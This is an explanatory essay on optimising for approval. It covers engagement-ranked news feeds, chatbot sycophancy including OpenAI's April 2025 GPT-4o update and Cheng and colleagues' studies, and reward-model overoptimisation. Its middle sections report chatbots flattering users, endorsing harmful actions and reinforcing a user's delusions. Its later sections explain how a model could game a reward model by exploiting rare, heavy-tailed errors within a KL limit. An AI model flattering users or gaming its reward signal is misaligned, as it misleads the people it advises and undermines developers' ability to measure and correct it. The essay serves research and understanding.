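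Some media companies select for approval by showing different readers different headlines for the same story and keeping the one that gets the most clicks. Social networks do it by ranking posts according to how likely each user is to react to them. Platforms can also survey users or offer a button for seeing less of something, but they rarely have this feedback for a given post. User behaviour therefore remains the main target, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

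### Potato chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, so the host refills it. If the guest was eating out of habit and hoping somebody would take the bowl away, the host has made things worse. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

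Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. "System 2" thinks ahead, and its preferences represent what the user really wants. Each item has a probability p of appealing to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to continue. After each item, there is a probability 1 − q that system 2 will gain nothing from further items.

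While system 2 is still interested, an item is worth v to it. Every item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the user sees another p/(1 − p) items on average before one fails to appeal to system 1. The average net benefit of a visit is therefore

v/(1 − q) − W × [1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)].

Suppose that q is 0.9, v is 2 and W is 1. With no system 1, the user views ten items and gains 10. If p is 0.8, the user views 14 items and gains 6, and if p is 0.9, the user views 19 items and gains only 1. Once p exceeds about 0.91, visits leave the user worse off, and system 2 foresees this and stops visiting. As p rises, the platform's measured engagement would therefore nearly double and then suddenly drop to zero.

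A long visit can also be a good sign. If p were zero and the content were good enough for the user to want 19 items, the gain would be 19. A platform that records only the length of visits can't distinguish this user from the one who gained 1. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform cares only about its users' welfare, so its mistake comes from treating behaviour as preference. Better intentions would not correct that mistake, but surveying even a small sample of users might. The model shows how clicks and welfare could diverge, but it contains no data on how often they do.

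### Headline tests at Upworthy

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, grew quickly by testing its headlines. Editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story and choose the most promising ones for a trial. The site then showed each visitor one of those headlines at random and counted clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these tests from 2013 to 2015. They covered about 105,000 variants, which people saw more than 370 million times and clicked 5.7 million times. The researchers kept the 12,448 tests that compared different headlines.

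In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one extra negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 views. Words expressing sadness raised the rate, words expressing joy or fear lowered it, and words expressing anger had no clear effect. Upworthy had promoted itself as a source of positive news, which is presumably what its readers came for, but they still clicked more on headlines with negative words.

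The evidence that wording affects clicks is strong because the site assigned headlines to visitors at random. The evidence that negative words affect clicks is somewhat weaker because editors didn't insert them at random, and headlines with negative words may also have been more vivid or specific.

The typical test compared four headlines. Keeping the winner is best-of-4, at most 0.64 nats, which is clearly mild optimisation. If the editors' first cut had always kept the headline that would have won among all 25, the total would be 2.26 nats, so the true figure lies between the two. In one test, for a story about cannabis, 0.94% of viewers clicked the best of four headlines and 0.58% clicked the worst. No single negative word could account for a gap that large. The tests selected for many things, and negativity was probably a minor one.

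Robertson and colleagues had no record of whether readers were glad they had clicked. But they found that later stories drew fewer clicks than earlier ones, and they suggest that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new. If they are right, the tests selected partly for novelty, which wore off as the site kept using the style.

### Ranking by predicted engagement

A headline test has to wait for people to click. A social network instead predicts how each user will react to each post and ranks the posts accordingly. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the procedure through the code that X, formerly Twitter, has published. When a user opens the main feed, the software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts. A model then estimates the probability that the user will like each post, repost it, reply to it or react in one of a dozen other ways. The basic score of a post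 is

w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …,

where the weights w set how much each reaction counts. X has not disclosed the weights it now uses. According to a document from 2023 that Bekavac and Mayer cite, a reply then counted 27 times as much as a like. With those weights, a post that 5% of users would like and nobody would answer scores 0.05. One that 1% would like and 1% would reply to scores 0.28.

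People often reply to a post to object to it. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports research finding that X's feed favours posts at odds with the values its users profess. The sample was 715 American users, according to 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026). The researchers suggest this may happen because users reply to posts they dislike. If so, the ranking counts some expressions of disapproval as approval.

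### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether users want what such a ranking selects. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Because people choose whom to follow, the chronological list already reflects any taste they have for angry accounts, so differences between the lists show what the ranking adds.

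| Engagement ranking compared with chronological order, in standard deviations | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets that the ranking selected were also more partisan and more hostile to opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They left readers feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether users come back. Readers reported a little more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

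Overall, users slightly preferred what the ranking gave them, and clicks conflicted with stated wishes only in politics. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than without it. Together, these results fit the potato-chip model, though the gap is modest, and some participants may have given the answer they thought they should give.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated approval. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader did not want more, then kept the top ten of the twenty or so available. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility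 towards the other side stayed about the same. The new feed also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

Stated approval is also a flawed measure, because people object to hostility mainly when it is aimed at them. When the researchers broke ties between equally scored tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostile content fell sharply and readers saw no more of their own side than before.

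The study had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to choose from. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. Some more recent evidence supports the basic finding about hostile content, though the effect seems to depend on the user. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that an algorithmic feed amplified toxic content by 80% for left-leaning users and had no significant effect for right-leaning ones.

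### Do feeds change political attitudes?

The largest experiments on social media feeds found no sign that showing people angrier posts makes them more hostile to their opponents. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users. In separate experiments, they put posts in chronological order, reduced reshared posts, and showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as null effects on polarisation and other political attitudes. The newest report from the 2020 research, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), describes an experiment that showed users about 70% fewer posts from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation. It also found no measurable effect on attitudes. The average user had seen few such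 posts to begin with, and a small minority had seen most of them, so an average effect near zero could hide effects on that minority.

After the election, Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argue that the report on the chronological-feed experiment failed to account for these changes. For part of the experiment, the comparison group for the chronological feed had an unusually cautious ranking.

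A second objection is that switching a ranking off may not undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

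The ranked feed had led new users to follow conservative activists, and people tend to keep following accounts after the ranking that recommended them is gone. This could explain why the Meta experiments, which switched a ranking off, found no effect. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may have been easier to influence. Neither switch affected how people felt about the two parties.

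Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed those feelings by targeting hostile content directly. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, they used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week in the summer before the 2024 election. Moving hostile and antidemocratic political posts down the feed made people's feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale. Adding more such posts made them 2.5 degrees colder. People also felt less angry while scrolling when they saw fewer of these posts, but a survey after the experiment showed no significant effect on their emotions.

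Stray and colleagues ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. They tried five alternative rankings, which promoted constructive posts, news, or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Together these narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. They changed time spent only slightly, reducing it by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and increasing it by 0.32 minutes a day on X. X's own ranking was therefore not maximising the time users spent there.

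People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially when the new ranking added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The version with added news had the largest estimated effect on polarisation, but a company that chose among the five versions by surveying users about their experience might well have rejected it.

The best-supported finding is that ranking by engagement can favour angrier and more hostile posts than people would see from the same accounts in chronological order. There is reasonable evidence that users don't want the political posts this ranking picks, but it comes mainly from one audit in 2023. Some experiments found real but small effects on attitudes. The two re-ranking experiments shifted feelings by only a degree or two, and neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found an effect on well-being.

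Whether users prefer algorithmic feeds overall depends on how one measures preference. In YouGov's survey of Americans, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones, but the heaviest users slightly preferred algorithmic feeds. When Gauthier and colleagues recruited their participants, 76% were using X's algorithmic feed, but it was the default, so the figure may reflect inertia as much as approval.

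### Why a feed presses harder than a newspaper

Showing someone one post instead of another is a small choice, and even a whole day's selection is not extreme. Piccardi and colleagues found that participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day. Keeping the top 158 of 1,700 candidates is about 2.4 nats of selection, and a newspaper editor who fills a few pages from a day's agency reports may discard as large a share.

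But the editor makes that selection once a day and learns little about how each reader responded. A feed selects again whenever the user opens it, based partly on what the user did last time. If someone follows an activist after seeing one popular post, the feed will have more of that activist's posts to choose from next time. Selection therefore builds on earlier winners, as in the repeated rounds of best-of-n. The feed also changes the habits of the people whose behaviour it measures, so it has some influence over its raters, which an Upworthy test hardly had.

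A feed also chooses separately for each person. Suppose a story's appeal to a reader is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, one shared by all readers and one personal. A newspaper that prints the most popular of four stories gains 1.03 standard deviations of the shared part. A feed that picks the best of the same four for each reader gains 1.46, because it can also use the personal part. Both apply 0.64 nats of pressure. The extra gain may come from a better match to the reader's interests or from a personal weakness, such as an inability to ignore health scares. In a newspaper, such weaknesses largely cancel out across the readership.

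The people who write posts adapt too. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they learn from a ranking what spreads, which gradually changes the posts available to everyone. Even a user who switches to chronological order then reads posts by people who have learned to write for the ranking. This might reconcile the small effects on individuals with larger effects on public debate, but it is an argument, and the size of the effect is unknown.

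Experiments that change the feeds of scattered individuals can't measure how ranking affects what people post, because both groups see posts from the same supply. For the same reason, Stray and colleagues expect their alternative rankings to reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them. To test this, researchers would have to change the ranking for an entire community, including the people who write for it.

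## Recognising flattery in chatbots trained on approval

Unlike a news feed, which can only choose among existing posts, a chatbot writes its answer for the person who will judge it, often moments after that person has said what they believe or hope to hear. If agreeing earns approval, the chatbot can easily do so. The resulting sycophancy can mean accepting a false statement, but Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *AI Sycophancy*, also include answers that fit a user's self-image, such as assuring someone who has behaved badly that they did the right thing.

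### How approval enters a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to give answers that score highly.

The score combines several reward signals. Some measure whether an answer is correct, safe or consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written statement of how its models should behave, and others measure whether people like it. A company can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users as well as the comparisons by paid raters that RLHF relies on. Any bias towards agreement is likely to be stronger in users' ratings, because users are judging advice about their own quarrels or comments on their own business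 plans, while paid raters usually judge strangers' conversations.

Approval also influences which model is released after training. OpenAI gives a promising model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares it with the existing model on thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The company can therefore select for approval even if it used no thumbs-up data in training. It released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many small adjustments that it had tested separately. Each update was another round of selection, with approval among the criteria.

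The weights on the signals decide what happens when they conflict. Take a candid answer that scores 0.7 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, and a flattering one that scores 0.5 and 0.8. If approval has a weight of w and quality a weight of 1 − w, the flattering answer wins whenever

0.4 × w > 0.2 × (1 − w),

which means whenever w is above one-third. At a weight of 0.3 training favours candour, and at 0.4 it favours flattery. The scores are invented, but they show how a modest change in the weights can reverse the direction of training without anybody deciding that the model should flatter people.

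### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI thinks something like this happened in April 2025. It had prepared an update to GPT-4o that changed how it used user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

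OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the model. The results of offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. These evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, but none of those used to approve a launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made that research part of the launch process.

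The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to do harm. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Neither kind of test was designed to detect a model encouraging an ordinary user's doubtful plan.

Users seemed to like the new model in the A/B test. The test probably measured their approval accurately, but it couldn't reveal faults in using approval to judge the model. The training signal and the test shared the same bias, so their agreement was weak evidence that the model had improved.

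Expert testers, who talked to the model at length, came closest to finding the problem. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had not asked them to look specifically for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impression against several favourable numbers, and it released the update because users had responded well.

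The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

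Flattery is easier to notice when it is addressed to somebody else. People were reading one another's conversations, which may be why the public recognised in a weekend what the test users had missed.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and explain known limitations when announcing updates. These changes address the checks that failed. Blocking launches on qualitative evidence is probably the most useful change, because the company already had the relevant warning in April.

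In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when users later discover that a chatbot misled them, but it helps less with personal advice. A person who drops a friend with a chatbot's encouragement may never find out what an apology would have achieved, and may be just as satisfied a year later. OpenAI also planned to let users choose among several default personalities, which gives them more control but also lets those who enjoy flattery choose it.

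The rollback to an older model did not end sycophancy in ChatGPT. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a user whose crisis took place mainly in May 2025. For nearly a month the chatbot encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical vulnerabilities in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. According to Adler, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages from this episode, so automatic detection was feasible. One case can't show how common such conversations were.

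### How often chatbots side with the user

Researchers had evidence that raters favour agreement well before the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, examined the choices of human raters and reward models. According to a summary by Lee (2026) in the Korean blog article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, both people and reward models were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's stated opinion. Both also chose a persuasively written sycophantic answer over a correct one in a non-negligible share of cases. Optimising answers against the reward models sometimes made them less accurate.

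Their work dealt largely with questions that have a right answer. The most extensive study of flattery so far looks at personal advice, which is harder to check. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers. One set of prompts consisted of 3,027 requests for personal advice. Among human replies to these that clearly approved or disapproved of what the person had done or planned to do, 39% approved, compared with an average of 87% for the models.

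The difference is 48 percentage points, and the models approved more than twice as often. The paper's headline says that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", and 49 appears to be the average of the percentage-point gaps on its three sets of prompts. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* turned this into "49 percent more likely", which would put the models at about 58% on these questions instead of 87%.

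An October 2025 preprint with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the underlying counts, which make the result look less extreme. Most replies contained no clear verdict (69% of people's and between 57% and 86% of each model's). The researchers excluded these because human annotators could not reliably distinguish implied approval from neutrality. When all replies are counted, people explicitly approved in 12% and the models in about 25%, although Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5 approved no more often than people. Explicit disapproval differed more sharply, at 19% for people and about 3% for the models. The models' low rate of disapproval therefore seems at least as important as their high rate of approval.

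The second set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them on average. The human figure is zero because the researchers selected only posts with an unfavourable verdict, and a second group of readers would surely have excused some of the posters. A third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Among replies with a clear verdict, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for Qwen2.5 to 71% for DeepSeek-V3.

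The human baseline is also biased. Most of the human advice was top-voted Reddit comments, so it too had been selected for approval, but by onlookers rather than the person seeking advice. Onlookers may enjoy a harsh reply, and one top-voted comment told its recipient, "You're deluded." Some of the gap between people and models may therefore reflect Reddit's harshness. Cheng and colleagues report that their results for the disputes hold when they use the judgements of paid online workers instead.

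The version of GPT-4o tested was from November 2024, before the faulty update. The kind of model that OpenAI regarded as balanced therefore already tended to side with users.

### What flattery does to users

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person whom onlookers had judged to be at fault in one of four disputes, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it over eight exchanges. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. They instructed both to be polite and empathic.

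| Supportive replies compared with critical ones, in points on a 1–7 scale | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.42 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +0.54 | +0.61 |

People who discussed a real conflict with the supportive version also trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more. When participants wrote messages to the other person in a dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support. Participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much.

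Random assignment makes it clear that the replies caused these differences, but their meaning is less certain because no group received neutral advice. A neutral condition would have been hard to create, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The table therefore shows the difference between people who were told they were right and people who were told they were wrong. Some of the difference in willingness to apologise may come from criticism raising it rather than flattery lowering it.

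The experiments also do not establish that the supported participants were worse off. For the live conversations, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts in which either side might have had a case, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards and did not check whether friendships recovered. The safest conclusion is that a chatbot's verdict changes how people see a quarrel, whether or not the verdict is right, and that people rate a favourable verdict as better advice.

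An experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, adds an ordinary chatbot to the comparison. As Lee reports, 438 participants each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model without special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts in more depth. The ordinary model scored about the same as the validating one on attraction, enjoyment and engagement.

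This supports a check that Cheng and colleagues made on their own experiment, in which they fed the participants' conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without the special instructions. Both models endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the supportive version's than to the critical version's. Hall and Hart's outcomes are weaker evidence, though, because feeling that one has learned is another self-report, and long replies may come from having to defend oneself. As Lee notes, they studied one conversation on one kind of topic and did not test whether anyone made a better decision.

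Flattery also affects people outside personal quarrels. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which people discussed gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare with chatbots, some of which were told to validate them. The sycophantic chatbots led people to see themselves more favourably relative to the average person. People are poorly placed to notice that their view of themselves is inflated, let alone give the chatbot a lower rating for it.

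### How a slight preference becomes a habit

In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, participants rated the supportive chatbot's quality less than half a point higher, out of seven, than the critical chatbot's. The reported uncertainty in that difference implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normal, a randomly chosen person who received support would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who received criticism only about 59% of the time, and many people would prefer the criticism.

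Training can turn this narrow majority into near-uniform behaviour. A standard reward model converts a 59% preference into a score advantage of ln(0.59/0.41), or 0.36. When training maximises score minus τ × KL, the optimum multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.36/τ). If flattering and candid answers start out equally likely, a strong penalty of τ = 1 gives the flattering answer a 59% share, while τ = 0.1 gives it about 97%. Even at 97%, the KL divergence from the original model is under 0.6 nats, less than the 0.64 nats for choosing the best of four samples.

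The calculation assumes that the two answers differ only in flattery and that no other signal counteracts the preference for it. In practice, signals for accuracy can do so, as OpenAI's primary reward signal had done. But the calculation shows why a company might see little cause for concern in its rating data and still end up with a model that flatters almost everybody, and why a small change from the original model is weak evidence that sycophancy has stayed small.

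### Flattery in late 2026

In recent tests, models differed widely in how often they agreed with a user's false claims. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of seven models in which a user kept repeating the same false statement, for example that a square has five sides. The share of replies that affirmed the statement ranged from 0.08% to 12.3%, depending on the model. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the claim during one conversation, so a test that asks each question once could miss the problem.

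These results are encouraging for plain facts, at least with the better models. They are little evidence about personal advice, where no such fact settles the question. On personal advice, Hall and Hart's ordinary chatbot still resembled the validating one. The two kinds of test are too different to show whether the newest models flatter less than those of 2025.

Simple instructions can reduce flattery. Lee describes a test by Lorenzo De La Rosa and Vijay Madisetti at Georgia Tech, who ran 1,280 conversations between eight models and simulated users with delusional beliefs, using 16 scenarios drawn from clinical material. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs merely to please the user cut the number of replies affirming a delusion by 73.8%. Also having the models check their answers before replying raised the reduction to 77%. The test did not involve real patients or show that the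 instruction prevents harm.

Such an instruction leaves the incentive in place. Hall and Hart's participants were less willing to return to a chatbot that challenged them, so a company that chooses its default settings by user approval may drop the correction that made its model more honest. Lee suggests letting users set how much a chatbot challenges them, but making restraint the default for counselling and important decisions.

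Many people already use chatbots for such decisions. In a South Korean government survey that Lee cites, 44% of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for mental health or counselling. Of that group, 18% said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. The survey doesn't show how many of those decisions were mistakes.

### When agreement helps

A chatbot that agrees with someone who is right is giving a correct answer, and always disagreeing would be as useless as always agreeing. Cheng and colleagues accept that approval of ordinary requests for advice may do no harm, and a person who has left a violent partner may well need to hear that leaving was reasonable. Lee argues, against an overly simple reading of Hall and Hart, that comfort can also be the purpose of a conversation. When someone has had a terrible day, a chatbot that opens with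 objections may be accurate but cruel.

A high rate of agreement does not prove that a chatbot is flattering its users, so it is more useful to test whether its judgement depends on the facts or on what the user wants to hear. Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy* calls conforming to a user's incorrect belief "regressive" sycophancy. With factual questions, a tester can state a false belief and see whether the answer changes. With a quarrel, the tester can describe the same events from each party's side. If the chatbot tells each of them that they were right and the other was unreasonable, at least one of the answers was flattery. Lee suggests that users list their options without saying which they favour, then reveal their preference and see whether the advice changes.

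Kindness and agreement are also separable. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and the verdict of the replies. A warm, informal style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The verdict affected both, though that effect may not have been harmful. Removing compliments and emojis would therefore leave most of the problem in place. A model could remain friendly and still tell a user that they owed someone an apology.

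A supportive reply can acknowledge a feeling without endorsing the conclusion a person has drawn from it. "You were hurt" doesn't imply "you were right to cut her off". *Managing Anger* (2026) tests a technique based on this distinction with 1,208 people who recalled an event at work that had made them angry. The technique combines validating the emotion with reappraisal, which means helping someone see the event differently. A flattering reply tends to omit the reappraisal. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, fewer than 10% of the supportive chatbot's messages raised the other person's point of view, and the critical chatbot raised it far more often. Testers can easily check whether a reply considers the absent party, without having to decide who was at fault.

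Replies that look harmless one at a time may still do harm as a pattern. Goichman-Magril (2026), in *Is AI making your crisis worse?*, reports a clinical psychologist's warning that repeated reassurance may reinforce unhealthy patterns. Someone who asks every evening whether their partner still loves them could get a kind, reasonable answer that deserves its thumbs-up each time, yet become steadily less able to tolerate the doubt. To detect this, a developer has to examine whole conversations, sometimes weeks of them, with help from people who did not receive the reassurance.

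## Finding the point where more optimisation makes results worse

The studies of hospitals, feeds and chatbots mostly compared ratings with outcomes at a single level of optimisation pressure. This can show that a rating is flawed, but not how far one can safely optimise it. Finding that limit requires raising the pressure in steps and measuring both the rating and the true value at each step. Whether overoptimisation occurs, meaning that the true value falls while the rating still rises, depends on the kind of errors in the ratings, and especially on errors among the very highest ratings.

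In the earlier example, where a rating is the true value plus an independent error and both are normally distributed with the same spread, selecting indefinitely would waste effort but do no harm. By the formula from Gao and colleagues, half of any lead in the ratings is a lead in true value, so best-of-4 gains 0.73 standard deviations of true value and best-of-1,000 gains 2.3. The earlier table gave smaller numbers because its unit was the standard deviation of the ratings, which is √2 times as large.

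### Errors with heavy tails

That reassuring result depends on how rare large errors are. In a normal distribution, an error more than five standard deviations above average occurs about once in 3.5 million options. Suppose instead that ratings are exactly right for 999 options in 1,000, and that a software fault greatly inflates the rating of the remaining one. The faults are unrelated to quality, and they vary so much in size that when a search turns up several, the option with the largest fault wins. The best option wins if the search turns up no faults, but otherwise the winner is no better on average than an option picked at random.

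| Options rated (n) | Chance that a fault decides the winner | Winner's expected true value, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.03 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% | 0.00 |

In the table, the winner's rating keeps rising as the number of options grows, but its true value peaks at roughly 150 options. With 10,000 options, the search does no better than a random pick.

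Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. A distribution has a heavy tail, as financial returns do, if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If rating errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, and a process keeps only options rated above some threshold, the average true value of those options returns to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. This happens because a rating is the sum of true value and error, and when it is extremely high, a large error almost always accounts for it, so the rating is hardly any evidence of quality. If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without limit.

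"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, because selecting loses its benefit but the selected options are no worse than unselected ones.

### Why a KL limit may not help

A KL limit, which developers hope will keep a model where its reward model is accurate, can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The model can then stay within the limit and still obtain an enormous average score by changing its behaviour only very rarely.

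Suppose the probability that an answer's error exceeds x points is 1/x³, for any x above 1. A model answers as it originally did 99% of the time, and in the other 1% it gives answers whose errors exceed 1,000 points. Such answers were originally one in a billion, and their errors average 1,500 points, so the model's average score rises by about 15 points. The KL is close to 0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹), or 0.15 nats after including the slight drop in the share of other answers. If the model instead gives answers with errors above 100,000 points once in every 10,000 replies, its average score again rises by about 15, but the KL is only 0.0024 nats. Making the errors rarer and larger can bring the KL as close to zero as we like for the same gain. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, raising their average by 15 would take at least 112 nats.

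In the second case, 9,999 replies in 10,000 are the same as before. As long as true value has a light tail, its average barely moves, so users gain almost nothing from the 15 points.

Kwa and colleagues proved that such models exist but did not show that training finds them. They think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the KL are more likely to both grow, which could allow real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed value, because once the average score is very high, a system can gain more by lowering quality and using the KL this frees for more severe errors. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports experiments with scores constructed to have heavy tails. Under a KL penalty, the true score rose and then fell. Under a Rényi penalty, which is larger for shifts of probability onto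 a few extreme outputs, the true score followed the proxy more steadily.

Ratings on a five-star scale can't have a heavy tail, because none can exceed five. Reward models usually have no maximum score. A developer can impose one, but this may introduce a new error. For example, if a trading program's recorded profits and losses are capped, it has no incentive to keep a loss from growing past the cap.

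Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy-tailed errors. They could observe only the scores, but light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts looked approximately normal, although its scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A chatbot that gave the best of these 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats but raised its average score by less than 0.03 points. Heavy tails are therefore probably not a problem for these two models, at least within the range the search could reach.

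### Measuring the curve

The founding experiment on overoptimisation found that more optimisation did not always help, although one might expect it to if errors in reward models have light tails. Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It chose the better answer in each pair, and its scores counted as the true value. They trained smaller reward models, of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices, using 100,000 of them with a tenth held back for testing. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the scores from both the small model and the large one.

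With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the change in the large model's score, which rose and then fell:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

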